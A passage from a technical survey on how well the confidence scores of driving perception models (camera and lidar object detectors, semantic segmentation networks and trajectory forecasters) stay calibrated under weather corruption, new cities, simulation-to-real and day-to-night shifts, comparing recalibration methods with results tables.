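Beemelmanns and colleagues ran the most detailed test on driving data. They used PETR, which detects objects in images from six cameras, and a lidar detector with the same transformer design. They call the lidar detector SECOND after its encoder, but it isn't the anchor-based SECOND that other studies tested on KITTI and Waymo. They trained both detectors on the nuScenes training set, then fitted the corrections on the first 40% of the validation set and tested them on the remaining 60%.

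They simulated the shift with MultiCorrupt, which contains artificially altered nuScenes recordings. They tested PETR on snow, fog, motion blur, brightness and darkness, and the lidar detector on snow, fog, motion blur, missing points, missing beams and a displaced sensor. They fitted every correction on unaltered data.

The table gives D-ECE in percent, averaged over the ten object classes, with each class counting equally. It is also averaged over twelve confidence cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.60, so that the ranking of the detectors doesn't depend on the choice of a single cut-off.

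| Correction | PETR, clean | PETR, corrupted | SECOND, clean | SECOND, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| One temperature | 7.9 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 15.8 |
| One temperature per class | 5.3 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 13.4 |
| One Platt scaling | 7.8 | 12.1 | 10.1 | 15.8 |
| Platt scaling per class | 4.0 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 7.0 |
| One isotonic regression | 7.5 | 12.0 | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| Isotonic regression per class | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |

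Corrections fitted per class still reduced error substantially under corruption. Isotonic regression per class left PETR with a little over half of its uncorrected error, and SECOND with less than a third. Beemelmanns and colleagues write that under corruption the recalibrated detectors come close to the uncalibrated ones. That is true of PETR with a single correction for all classes, where the error was 12.0 to 12.3, compared with 13.0 uncorrected. But such corrections had barely helped PETR on clean data either, so there was little benefit to lose.

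The corrections kept roughly their full benefit on corrupted data. Isotonic regression per class lowered PETR's D-ECE by 5.6 points on both clean and corrupted data. For SECOND, the reductions were 13.6 points on clean data and 15.4 on corrupted data. But corruption also added about 4.5 points of error for PETR, with or without this correction. An engineer who measured an error of 1.9 on clean recordings would see it nearly quadruple in bad weather.

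The per-class corrections probably did so much better because the mix of classes is uneven. Suppose a detector returns nine times as many cars as traffic cones, and at a confidence of 0.6 its car detections are correct 70% of the time and its cone detections 50%. A single correction raises both confidences to 0.68. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 10 points to 2 for cars and grows from 10 to 18 for cones, so the average over the two classes is still 10. The number of fitted parameters doesn't explain the difference, because the single isotonic regression for SECOND had 330 parameters at a cut-off of 0.30, far more than the 20 of Platt scaling per class, and still did much worse.

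Calibration error also depended on the type of corruption. After isotonic regression per class, PETR's error was 5.9 in fog and 9.1 in overexposed images. The lidar detector's error ranged from 4.4 when points were missing at random to 11.0 when the sensor was displaced. Displacing the sensor would cause a high error if the confidences stayed high while the boxes moved away from the real cars, as with a turned lidar.

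The localisation-aware error, in which a box's credit falls to zero at 2 metres from the true centre, stayed much higher for the camera detector. Isotonic regression per class lowered it only from 27.2 to 22.9 on clean data, and it was 24.3 under corruption. For the lidar detector, the same correction lowered it from 17.4 to 9.1 on clean data and from 21.6 to 11.1 under corruption. This error can be large even when D-ECE is zero. For example, if boxes at confidence 0.7 are right 70% of the time but the correct ones are on average 0.8 m off, the correct boxes earn an average credit of 0.6. The average over all the boxes is then 0.42, which is 28 points below their confidence. Such position errors are common for cameras because they have to estimate distance.

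### Error ranges lose more than confidences do

Both detectors also output error ranges for the position, size and direction of each box. The table gives the miscalibration area of these ranges in percent, first for clean data and then for corrupted data. All corrections are per class.

| Correction | PETR, position | PETR, size | SECOND, position | SECOND, size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 / 5.1 | 4.6 / 6.2 | 4.7 / 6.4 | 4.6 / 6.3 |
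| Temperature | 1.7 / 3.8 | 2.1 / 4.2 | 1.5 / 5.3 | 1.9 / 5.1 |
| Distance only | 2.4 / 7.4 | 2.4 / 4.7 | 4.7 / 9.9 | 2.1 / 6.1 |

The remark about falling back to the uncalibrated level fits these results better. Temperature scaling improved the lidar detector's position ranges by 3.2 points on clean data and by 1.1 points under corruption. For PETR, the improvement fell from 2.7 points to 1.3.

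The last row describes a rule that ignores the detector's variances and widens each position range in proportion to the object's distance. For PETR, it worked nearly as well as temperature scaling on clean data, but under corruption its ranges were worse than with no correction at all. The rule gives a car 30 m away the same position range in snow as in sunshine, whereas a variance predicted by the network can change with the image.

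Direction was hardest for both detectors. After temperature scaling, the error for PETR was 8.1 on clean data and 10.3 under corruption, and the error for SECOND was 6.0 on clean data and 8.4 under corruption.

### When the home correction does harm

Tomani, Gruber and colleagues tested how well corrections fitted on ordinary images work on distorted ones (*Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, 2021). They used seven image classifiers and photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, with distortions such as blur, snow and noise. Compared with no correction, a temperature fitted on ordinary images raised the calibration error of two networks, including MobileNetV2, whose error rose from 0.063 to 0.143. Isotonic regression raised the error of six. In the driving test, isotonic regression per class was among the best corrections, so a ranking of methods on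 photographs is a poor guide to their ranking on lidar.

In a study of search-and-rescue robots, a setting that seems closer to driving, a correction fitted in simulation made calibration worse on real images. Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues, in *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026), fitted corrections on simulated images of a disaster arena and applied them to photographs of a real one. Their segmentation network labelled only 1% of the pixels in the photographs, but 98.5% of those labels were right, at confidences close to 1. The temperature fitted in simulation, 18.96, lowered the average confidence on those pixels to roughly 0.34 and raised the ECE from 0.035 to 0.642.

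This failure was underconfidence, whereas the usual worry is overconfidence, and it affected a tiny, easy part of each image. In the same study, a temperature fitted in simulation lowered the real-world error of a second network, a terrain classifier, from 0.403 to 0.067. That classifier was overconfident by a similar amount in simulation and in the real world, so its scores needed about the same correction.

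### Fitting the correction on spoiled data

If a correction fitted on ordinary data is too optimistic elsewhere, engineers can degrade the data before fitting. Tomani and colleagues added random noise to the held-out images at ten strengths, chosen so that the network's accuracy fell in even steps down to guessing, and fitted the usual corrections to these noisy images. They then tested the corrections on 28 kinds of distortion that they had not used in the fit.

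Fitting isotonic regression to noisy images improved calibration for all eleven networks tested. For ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the average calibration error on distorted ImageNet images fell from 0.142 to 0.037. ResNet-50 mistook a doormat photographed from an unusual angle for a handkerchief with a confidence of 0.91. The ordinary correction lowered this to 0.85 and the noise-fitted one to 0.45. Confidence for a doormat in an ordinary photograph stayed at 0.99.

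Temperature scaling gained less from fitting on noisy images. For one network, VGG19 on ImageNet, fitting this way raised the calibration error under distortion from 0.045 to 0.093. It also raised the error at home to about that of the uncorrected network. A single temperature can't be right for both settings. In the invented example, a compromise temperature of 4 gives a confidence of 73%, which is too low at home and too high in the new place.

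Isotonic regression fitted on noisy images did not have this drawback at home. Distorted images tend to get lower scores, so a flexible function can reduce low scores sharply and leave high ones almost unchanged. This doesn't help when the network gives a distorted image a high score.

Tomani and colleagues tested only image classifiers. For a driving detector, random pixel noise would be a crude substitute for missing lidar beams or a wet lens. But a team could fit its corrections on simulated fog and snow instead.

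### Correcting each object by how familiar it is

A temperature fitted once gives a car in sunshine and a shape in a snowstorm the same confidence if they have the same raw score. Density-aware calibration also uses a measure of how closely each input resembles the training data. *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios* (2023) combined this idea with existing corrections for image classifiers, and Beemelmanns and colleagues adapted it to detectors.

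PETR and its lidar counterpart use 900 queries, vectors of 256 numbers that each represent one possible object. The network updates the queries with sensor data and turns each into a box, class scores and error ranges. Beemelmanns and colleagues ran the training set through the finished detector and saved the queries that matched real objects. For each class, they then trained a normalizing flow on the saved queries. A normalizing flow is a network of reversible steps that reshape a complicated cloud of points into a simple bell-shaped one. Because the steps are reversible, it can compute how densely the saved queries lie around any new query.

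In use, the method computes this density for each query, combines the classes in proportion to their frequency, and puts its logarithm on a scale from 0 to 1. It then expresses the result as a deviation $d$ from the average on the calibration data, in standard deviations. An object with $d=-2$ is much less familiar than the average one. The temperature becomes

$$T(d)=T\,\bigl(1+\gamma\tanh(s\,d)\bigr),$$

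where $T$ and $s$ come from the fit on the calibration data and $\gamma$ is a chosen limit. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so with $\gamma=0.2$ the temperature changes by at most 20%. The variances of the boxes get a similar factor. For isotonic regression, the method adds a multiple of $d$ to the confidence and fits the staircase to the sum, so two boxes with equal confidence can end up with different ones.

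The limit keeps a few odd objects from getting absurd corrections, but it also restricts how much the method can correct the confidence. In the invented example, the temperature could rise from 2 to at most 2.4, which would lower the confidence from 88% to 84%, while the boxes are right 62% of the time. Raising the limit to 0.4 didn't help PETR, whose error under corruption was 9.7 at both settings, and lowered SECOND's only from 13.0 to 12.7. The method is also constrained by its fit, because the correction for unfamiliarity is based on the least familiar objects on ordinary streets and has to be extrapolated to a snowstorm.

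Averaged over the corruptions, adding density to per-class isotonic regression lowered D-ECE from 7.4 to 7.2 for PETR and from 7.1 to 6.9 for SECOND. Beemelmanns and colleagues list each corruption separately in their supplement, where PETR's D-ECE fell from 8.4 to 6.5 in darkness but rose from 5.9 to 6.9 in fog. The D-ECE of SECOND, the lidar detector, also rose in fog, from 6.4 to 7.0.

The gain was much larger where the starting point was poor. With a single isotonic regression for all classes, density lowered SECOND's error under corruption from 15.7 to 10.0. Density also lowered the error on clean data, from 9.9 to 5.2, so most of the gain isn't a response to bad weather. Perhaps density partly indicates an object's class, which a per-class fit already takes into account.

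Computing the densities took 9 milliseconds for 300 queries on a data-centre graphics processor. A simpler density model took 0.6 milliseconds, but its error for PETR was 7.43, practically the same as the 7.45 from isotonic regression without densities.

The method did more for the lidar detector's error ranges. Its position error under corruption fell from 5.3 with temperature scaling to 4.0, and in snow from 4.5 to 2.2. For PETR it fell only from 3.8 to 3.5. But with a displaced lidar, the density-aware ranges had an error of 8.9, worse than both the temperature-scaled ranges (7.6) and the uncorrected ones (8.2).

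### From Boston to Singapore

To test a change of place, Beemelmanns and colleagues trained PETR and fitted its corrections on the Boston recordings of nuScenes, then tested it on the Singapore recordings. All corrections are per class, and errors are in percent.

| Correction | D-ECE | Localisation-aware error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 26.7 |
| Temperature | 8.5 | 25.7 |
| Platt scaling | 6.3 | 24.9 |
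| Isotonic regression | 5.1 | 24.7 |
| Temperature with density | 8.0 | 25.1 |
| Platt scaling with density | 5.8 | 23.4 |
| Isotonic regression with density | 3.6 | 21.8 |

Isotonic regression fitted in Boston halved the error in Singapore, and the density method removed 29% of what was left. This is the density method's strongest result with corrections fitted per class. The method may work better on real differences between cities than on simulated weather, but the test covers only one detector and one pair of cities.

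The paper doesn't give the Boston-trained detector's error in Boston, so how much the move itself added to the error is unknown. The detector's uncorrected error after the move, 10.1, is only a little above the 8.6 of the PETR trained and tested on both cities, but that is a different detector with more training data.

The error ranges did worse than the confidences. Beemelmanns and colleagues expected geometry to change little between cities, yet the uncorrected miscalibration area in Singapore was 10.1 for position and 11.8 for size, about twice as high as for the other PETR under corruption. A temperature fitted in Boston lowered these to 8.6 and 7.5, and adding density lowered each by another 0.1. Either geometry does change between Boston and Singapore, or a detector trained on fewer scenes predicts poor ranges everywhere. A test in Boston would have distinguished between these explanations.

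### Why ensembles and dropout did not help

Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout need no fitted correction, so they could in principle avoid the problem. Beemelmanns and colleagues tested an ensemble of six separately trained detectors, and dropout using six runs with 30% of units switched off. On clean nuScenes data, neither improved on the single uncorrected detector.

| Method | PETR, D-ECE | PETR, mAP | SECOND, D-ECE | SECOND, mAP |
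|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single detector | 8.6 | 38.3 | 15.5 | 54.5 |
| Dropout, six runs | 9.5 | 36.9 | 16.5 | 51.8 |
| Ensemble of six | 9.1 | 33.2 | 16.0 | 50.8 |

Before the six lists of boxes from a detector ensemble can be averaged, software must decide which boxes belong to the same object, a step that classifier ensembles don't need. Beemelmanns and colleagues grouped nearby boxes of the same class, discarded unmatched boxes, and averaged each group. They blame this step for the poor results. Cones and barriers in nuScenes often stand so close together that the grouping merges neighbouring objects. Earlier work on KITTI, which has only cars, pedestrians and cyclists, had less of this problem. Using twelve runs instead of six didn't help, and neither did other grouping rules.

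The rule about partners may also do harm. If only one of six detectors finds a pedestrian, the rule deletes the disagreement that an ensemble is meant to reveal.

The position ranges were far worse calibrated than the confidences. Their miscalibration area was 29 for the PETR ensemble and 36 for dropout, compared with 4.4 for the variances that a single PETR predicts. The ranges were mostly too narrow, probably in part because the software grouped only boxes that were already close together, which limited the spread within a group. Six camera detectors trained on the same images may also misjudge a car's distance in the same way. The ranges also used only the spread between boxes, whereas the method of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues adds the variance that each copy predicts.

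This is weak evidence against ensembles under shift. The paper reports ensemble results only for clean data, so it doesn't show whether the detectors disagreed more in snow or in Singapore, and that added disagreement is the main reason for using an ensemble. Forecasters are an easier case because their ensembles don't need to match up boxes.

Two methods that change the training instead of the outputs also failed to improve D-ECE here. The better one, from Cal-DETR, gave a D-ECE of 9.3 for PETR and 15.5 for SECOND. This agrees with Kuzucu and colleagues, who found that isotonic regression beat Cal-DETR by more than 7 points of D-ECE on COCO photographs.

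### A few labels from the new place

Feng and colleagues also refitted their corrections with 1% of the nuScenes data, which worked better than fitting them on all the KITTI calibration data. The average error on nuScenes fell from 0.126 to 0.078 with temperature scaling and from 0.120 to 0.030 with isotonic regression.

The numbers in the invented example make this plausible. If annotators check 100 boxes from the new place with a raw score of 4 and find 62 correct, the true rate is very likely between 52% and 72%. That range is wide, but it excludes the 88% from home.

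Which correction is safe depends on the amount of calibration data. When Feng and colleagues reduced the KITTI calibration set to 1%, isotonic regression and temperature scaling both still worked on KITTI. At 0.4%, isotonic regression failed but temperature scaling still worked. Fitting a separate correction for each class makes the shortage worse, because a detector with ten classes needs labelled examples of each, and a day of recording in a new city may contain hundreds of cars but no construction vehicles.

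## Can a segmentation network's confidence be trusted from simulator to street and from day to night?

Confidence is easier to check in segmentation than in detection because evaluators don't have to match predicted boxes to cars. A segmentation network gives every pixel a probability for each class, and the largest is its confidence. Cityscapes has 19 classes and images of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels. ECE treats every pixel as a separate prediction, so each image yields about 2.1 million of them.

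### Why the road dominates the score

Road, buildings and sky fill most of a street image and are usually easy to label. A pedestrian 130 pixels tall and 40 wide covers about 5,200 pixels, or 0.25% of the image. If the network labels that whole pedestrian as road with 0.99 confidence, ECE rises by at most 0.25 percentage points.

A low ECE can hide large errors on small objects. Suppose a network is perfectly calibrated on 99% of the pixels and overconfident by 40 percentage points on the 1% that show people. Its ECE is 0.4%. If the pixels showing people had the same total weight as all the others, the error would be 20%. Some researchers balance the classes in this way, so their figures are much higher than ordinary ECE and aren't comparable with it.

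The standard accuracy score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), gives each class equal weight. For each class, it divides the number of pixels the network correctly assigned to it by the number that belong to the class in the prediction, the labels or both, then averages over the classes. A network that starts to miss poles, bicycles and pedestrians in a new place can lose a lot of mIoU while its ECE hardly changes.

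### Cityscapes networks in India and in bad weather

*Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough comparison of segmentation networks under real shifts. It takes networks trained on Cityscapes and tests them on IDD, recorded in and around Hyderabad and Bangalore, and on ACDC, recorded in fog, rain and snow and at night. It scores only the 19 Cityscapes classes, so a confident label on an autorickshaw, which isn't one of them, doesn't count as an error.

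The older designs in the comparison used ResNet, a convolutional network, with 18, 50 or 101 layers. The newer ones were three transformers (SETR, Segmenter and SegFormer) and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with changes borrowed from transformers. The appendix to *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* gives exact figures for four networks. The table shows mIoU first and ECE second, both in percent.

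| Network | Cityscapes | IDD | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.5 / 0.7 | 57.2 / 5.2 | 46.7 / 19.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 81.6 / 0.8 | 65.7 / 5.3 | 60.6 / 20.1 |
| Segmenter | 76.2 / 0.8 | 62.0 / 4.1 | 63.2 / 18.6 |
| SegFormer-B5 | 80.9 / 1.9 | 62.5 / 6.5 | 59.4 / 21.4 |

ResNet-50 lost 30 points of mIoU between Cityscapes and ACDC and Segmenter lost only 13, but their calibration errors on ACDC were within a point of each other. The two networks scored almost the same on Cityscapes, so testing there would not have revealed Segmenter's advantage in accuracy.

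De Jorge and colleagues found that the mIoU error (100 minus mIoU) on ACDC was about two times the best home value for newer networks and three times for ResNets. ECE was about 40 times the best home value for all of them. That ratio is large partly because the best-calibrated network had an ECE of only about half a percentage point at home. For the four networks in the table, ECE on ACDC was 11 to 30 times each network's own home value. An ECE of 20 is still alarming, because it means that confidence and accuracy differ by 20 points on the average pixel.

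Deep networks tend to be overconfident on data unlike their training data. If that explains most of the calibration error here, the newer networks' accuracy and confidence on ACDC rose by about the same amount. Fewer errors make these networks safer, but their confidence is no better as a warning of the errors they still make.

### What recalibration recovered

A temperature fitted on Cityscapes reduced calibration error on that dataset but helped little on IDD and ACDC. De Jorge and colleagues then tried two corrections that vary with the input.

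The first method sorts the calibration images into 16 clusters by their content and fits a temperature for each cluster. A new image gets the temperature of the cluster it most resembles. This helped little when the calibration set contained only Cityscapes images, because a snowy night resembles none of the clusters. Randomly changing the colour and brightness of those images didn't reliably help either. When the calibration set also included labelled IDD and ACDC images, the calibration error fell to about the level of a correction fitted on the test domain itself.

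Using more clusters did not always lower the expected calibration error (ECE), even on the images used for the fit. Suppose that, at the same confidence, a network is underconfident by 10 points on one half of the images and overconfident by 10 points on the other. The two errors cancel, and ECE over all the images is zero. If separate temperatures leave both halves overconfident by 5 points, each half has improved, but the overall ECE has risen to 5.

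The second correction, local temperature scaling, trains a small network to predict a temperature for every pixel from the image and the raw scores. When fitted only on Cityscapes, it was clearly the best method on IDD and ACDC. For some segmentation networks, it beat a single temperature fitted on labelled ACDC images. On Cityscapes, a single temperature worked better.

The image seems to matter more in unfamiliar conditions. On ACDC, the small network did better when it received only the image than when it received only the raw scores, although results varied between architectures. A darker or blurrier image probably leads the small network to raise the temperature even when the raw scores indicate high confidence. Fitting on all three datasets lowered the error on IDD and ACDC further but raised it on Cityscapes. De Jorge and colleagues suspect that the harder images, with their large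 errors, dominated the fit.

De Jorge and colleagues measured how well confidence separates correct pixels from wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is random and 100 is perfect. ResNets scored higher on Cityscapes, and the newer networks scored higher on ACDC. Local temperature scaling raised the ACDC scores sharply.

Low average confidence over a whole image can also be a sign that the image is unfamiliar. The most accurate networks were worst at detecting unfamiliar images this way, and a small ResNet-18 was best. This is probably because a network that handles unfamiliar streets well stays confident on them.

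### Do larger pretrained networks change the picture?

More recent work adapts networks pretrained on very large image collections to street scenes. In *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge*, Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman (2024) used only Cityscapes to fine-tune DINOv2, a network pretrained on unlabelled images. Their decoder was a single linear layer that turns image features into class scores.

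The BRAVO challenge scored calibration on ACDC and on four sets of altered Cityscapes images, with effects such as raindrops on the lens, light flares and inserted objects. Over these five sets, the large DINOv2 network had an average mIoU of 75.9 and, without recalibration, an average ECE of 1.7. Kerssies and colleagues don't list the ECE for ACDC separately, but if each set counts equally, it can be at most 8.5, the value it would have if the other four sets had an error of zero. That limit is less than half of what de Jorge and colleagues measured for any network in the table.

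The size of the pretraining set doesn't explain this result. A small transformer pretrained on ImageNet-1K, a far smaller collection, also had an ECE of 1.7, although its mIoU was only 44.9. Its confidence must have fallen along with its accuracy. De Jorge and colleagues also found that a larger pretraining set made little difference to calibration. Kerssies and colleagues can't explain the low calibration errors and call for further study.

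The decoder may matter more. Replacing the linear layer on a very large DINOv2 network with Mask2Former, a more elaborate decoder that predicts whole regions, raised mIoU from 77.6 to 78.2 but also raised calibration error (ECE) from 1.8 to 5.0. Other simple designs have been poorly calibrated, though, so a simple decoder probably doesn't fully explain good calibration.

Comparisons with the other entries need caution. The challenge's SegFormer-B5 baseline had an ECE of 30.7, well above the 21 that de Jorge and colleagues measured for SegFormer-B5 on ACDC, so the two evaluations probably differed in more than the images. Some teams also submitted confidences that were not class probabilities. Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024), in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*, describe one entry whose confidence was a score for detecting unknown objects, rescaled to fit the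 file format, and a high ECE means little for such a score.

Newer evidence is less encouraging. Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026), in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, fine-tuned the smallest version of SAM2, another large pretrained network, on Cityscapes and tested it on Cityscapes images with severe artificial rain or fog. Its mIoU fell from 76.6 to 46.7 in rain and 54.0 in fog. They also tried four ways of estimating uncertainty:

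- Test-time augmentation averages the predictions for flipped and rescaled copies of the image.
- Monte Carlo dropout averages ten runs.
- The sub-ensemble has ten decoders that share one encoder, the part of the network that extracts image features. It costs less than a full deep ensemble.
- Evidential learning trains the network to output an amount of evidence $e_c\geq 0$ for each class and uses $(e_c+1)/\sum_k(e_k+1)$ as the probability. A pixel with no evidence gets 1/19 for every class.

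The table gives ECE in percent and the computing time per image.

| Method | Clear | Rain | Fog | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1.0 | 5.1 | 3.1 | 59 ms |
| Test-time augmentation | 1.8 | 0.8 | 7.5 | 203 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 656 ms |
| Sub-ensemble | 0.7 | 7.1 | 4.8 | 315 ms |
| Evidential learning | 5.0 | 12.2 | 14.3 | 73 ms |

The sub-ensemble was the best calibrated in clear weather but second worst in rain. Test-time augmentation was best in rain but second worst in fog. No method beat the single network in both, so choosing a method from the clear images would have made calibration worse in bad weather.

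The sub-ensemble's confidences matched its accuracy less closely than the single network's did, but its uncertainty was a better guide to which pixels were wrong. Landgraf and colleagues measured the share of wrong pixels whose uncertainty was above the image's median. In fog, that share was 89% for the sub-ensemble and 80% for the single network.

*Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) also reports that ensembles improve segmentation on corrupted Cityscapes images but don't reliably fix calibration. It warns about flexible corrections that can change a pixel's class as well as its confidence. Under strong corruption, one of these changed the class of 11.1% of the pixels and scored 57.7 on overlap (Dice), while a correction that kept every class scored 68.2.

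So ECE does not rise sharply for every network. The fine-tuned transformers in the BRAVO challenge stayed well calibrated on average, though nobody has established why. The SAM2 network's calibration error was three to five times as high in artificial weather but stayed far below 20. Artificial rain and fog may also harm calibration less than ACDC's real weather, so we can't tell from the two sets of results how much of the difference is due to the network.

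### From a video game to a real street

Simulated images are attractive for training because the software that draws them can also label the class of every pixel. Researchers commonly train on GTAv, 24,966 images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, or on SYNTHIA, 9,400 images of a simulated city, and test on Cityscapes. Simulated images differ from real ones in their surfaces, lighting, camera noise and arrangement of streets and traffic.

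*DA-Cal* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration for both of these shifts and for the move from Cityscapes to ACDC. The table shows its results for networks with the SegFormer-B5 encoder. The second column gives the error after DAFormer, a method that continues training on unlabelled target images using the network's own predictions as labels. The third gives the error when a temperature fitted on the source is also applied. The last is for a network trained on labelled target images. All errors are class-balanced ECE in percent, so they are higher than the figures from de Jorge and colleagues.

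| Source and target | No adaptation | Adapted | Adapted, source temperature | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTAv to Cityscapes | 21.0 | 12.6 | 10.3 | 6.3 |
| SYNTHIA to Cityscapes | 27.1 | 18.7 | 16.6 | 6.3 |
| Cityscapes to ACDC | 32.7 | 22.8 | 20.2 | 12.6 |

On Cityscapes, networks trained only on simulated images had three to four times the calibration error of a network trained on Cityscapes. The error was higher still when a network trained on clear real streets was tested on the bad-weather images of ACDC than when one trained on game images was tested on real streets. Part of the error on ACDC arises because the dataset is harder, as even a network trained on its labels had an error of 12.6, twice the Cityscapes figure. Relative to a network trained on the same dataset, the shift added about 20 points on ACDC and 15 to 21 points on Cityscapes.

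Local temperature scaling, which worked so well for de Jorge and colleagues, helped much less here. Fitted on Cityscapes and applied to the adapted network on ACDC, it lowered the error to 19.3, compared with 20.2 for a single temperature. The improvement could be smaller because the adapted network had already seen unlabelled ACDC images, or because the balanced score gives more weight to rare classes.

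### Night pixels that nobody can label

ACDC combines night with fog, rain and snow, so its overall ECE doesn't show how much worse a network does in the dark. Dark Zurich, a dataset made for the shift from day to night, pairs night images with daytime images of the same places. The pairing helps with a problem specific to darkness, which is that some pixels contain no information about what they show.

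A typical camera image stores brightness in 256 steps. If an unlit kerb and the road beside it are both recorded as step 0, no processing of those pixels can separate them, because different streets can produce the same pixels. Headlight glare can cause the same problem by pushing both to step 255. The network may still guess correctly from the surroundings, since the bottom of a street image is usually road, but the guess can't be checked against those pixels.

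Evaluators commonly leave such pixels out of the score. The BRAVO challenge, for example, excluded pixels hidden by the brightest part of a flare. These exclusions remove the pixels on which a network should be least confident, so the score does not penalize a network that labels a black region as road with a confidence of 0.99.

*Guided Curriculum Model Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (2019) instead keeps these pixels in the score, and so does the follow-up, *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (2020). Annotators mark the regions of the night image that they can't make out, which both papers call invalid, and use the matching daytime image to work out what is there. The network may answer "unknown" for any pixel whose confidence is below a threshold. The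 uncertainty-aware IoU for a class is then

$$\text{UIoU}=\frac{TP+TI}{TP+TI+FP+FN+FI}.$$

$TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ count the correct, false and missed pixels of the class, as usual. $TI$ counts the unreadable pixels of the class that the network marked as unknown, and $FI$ counts the readable ones that it marked as unknown. Marking a pixel as unknown therefore raises the score if the pixel is unreadable and lowers it if a person could have read it.

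Suppose 1,000 pixels of a night image show pavement, and 300 of them are unreadable. The network labels 650 of the readable pixels correctly and mistakes 50 for road. It guesses pavement for 100 of the unreadable pixels and road for the other 200. If it never answers "unknown", its score is the ordinary IoU, 750/1,000 or 0.75. If it marks all 300 unreadable pixels as unknown and changes nothing else, the score rises to 0.95. If it marks all 1,000 pixels as unknown, the score falls to 0.30.

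A network gains from the threshold only if it is less confident on the unreadable pixels than on the readable ones. Like AP, UIoU depends on how the network ranks pixels by confidence, not on whether the confidence values are accurate, so it complements ECE. Most of the calibration results above do not include UIoU.

### Lidar points in snow and fog

Lidar segmentation gives a class to each point instead of each pixel. *Calib3D* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) measured the calibration of 28 networks on ten datasets, most of them driving datasets. It computed ECE for each scan and then averaged over the scans, so an overconfident scan can't cancel an underconfident one.

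On unaltered nuScenes recordings, the networks' errors ranged from 2.3% to 4.9%. Kong and colleagues then tested MinkUNet, a voxel-based network, on altered recordings from nuScenes and SemanticKITTI, a version of KITTI with a label for every point. The table shows ECE in percent with no correction, with one temperature, and with their method, depth-aware scaling. Crosstalk means stray returns from other lidar pulses. The average covers all eight alterations they tested.

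| Test data | nuScenes | SemanticKITTI |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2.5 / 2.3 / 2.2 | 3.0 / 3.0 / 2.6 |
| Fog | 5.5 / 5.4 / 4.7 | 12.7 / 12.6 / 10.9 |
| Snow | 13.8 / 13.3 / 11.3 | 7.1 / 7.0 / 5.6 |
| Motion blur | 9.5 / 9.3 / 8.3 | 11.3 / 11.2 / 9.0 |
| Crosstalk | 13.6 / 13.0 / 9.7 | 4.9 / 4.8 / 3.5 |
| Missing beams | 2.6 / 2.5 / 2.5 | 2.9 / 2.8 / 2.8 |
| Different lidar | 4.3 / 4.2 / 3.2 | 3.2 / 3.1 / 3.0 |
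| Average | 6.8 / 6.6 / 5.6 | 6.1 / 6.0 / 5.0 |

Snow and crosstalk damaged calibration most on nuScenes, while fog and motion blur damaged it most on SemanticKITTI, so a test on one lidar doesn't show which conditions will do the most damage on another. Temperature scaling with a single temperature barely changed calibration on either dataset.

Missing beams left the error almost unchanged, but ECE includes only the points that the lidar returned. If fog or a missing beam removes every point on a pedestrian, ECE leaves out that pedestrian, much as D-ECE leaves out undetected objects.

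### Why confidence errors grow with distance

Kong and colleagues grouped the points by distance into ten 5 m bands and compared confidence with accuracy in each. Accuracy was low at middle and long range, but confidence didn't fall to match. This is probably because distant objects return few points, so the network has less information about their shape and they contribute little to its training. Scaling confidence with a single temperature has the same weakness, because the many nearby points dominate the fit.

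Depth-aware scaling multiplies the temperature by a factor that grows with a point's distance $d$ from the lidar:

$$\alpha=k_1 d+k_2,\qquad k_1>0,$$

with $k_1$ and $k_2$ fitted on labelled data. The method also has two base temperatures and uses the higher one for points whose confidence $\hat{c}$ makes $-\hat{c}\log\hat{c}$ exceed a threshold, which mostly selects points with lower confidence. None of this changes a point's class.

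In an invented example with $k_1=0.02$, $k_2=0.8$ and a base temperature of 1, the factor is 1.0 at 10 m and 1.6 at 40 m. A point with raw scores of 4, 2 and 0 gets a confidence of 0.87 at 10 m and 0.73 at 40 m. If the distant point gets a higher base temperature of 1.5, its confidence drops to 0.62.

Distance may not account for most of the improvement from depth-aware scaling. Kong and colleagues also tested meta-calibration, which ignores distance but gives uncertain points an equal probability for every class. Its average error was 5.7 on altered nuScenes data and 5.2 on altered SemanticKITTI data, compared with 5.6 and 5.0 for depth-aware scaling. They consider meta-calibration impractical for driving because it can change a point's class.

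Depth-aware scaling reduces the error in snow on nuScenes from 13.8 to 11.3, which is still five times the error on unaltered data. It makes the same correction for distance in snow as in clear air, as does the distance-only rule that Beemelmanns and colleagues tried for box positions.

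## How do trajectory forecasters fare in a city or dataset they have not seen?

Most trajectory forecasters receive tracks of road users' recent movement and usually a map, but no images or lidar scans. Snow and fog therefore affect them mainly through errors in the tracks. A new city changes their input more directly, because its roads have different shapes and its drivers may behave differently even on roads of the same shape.

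In a typical test, a forecaster predicts six possible paths for one car over the next six seconds. For a car near a junction, three paths might go straight at different speeds with a total probability of 0.7, two might turn right with a total of 0.25, and one might turn left with 0.05. The survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how planning software uses such forecasts to rule out routes that could end in a collision. If left turns are common at similar junctions in a new city, 0.05 is too low, and the planner may not leave room for the car to turn left.

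### What changes between datasets

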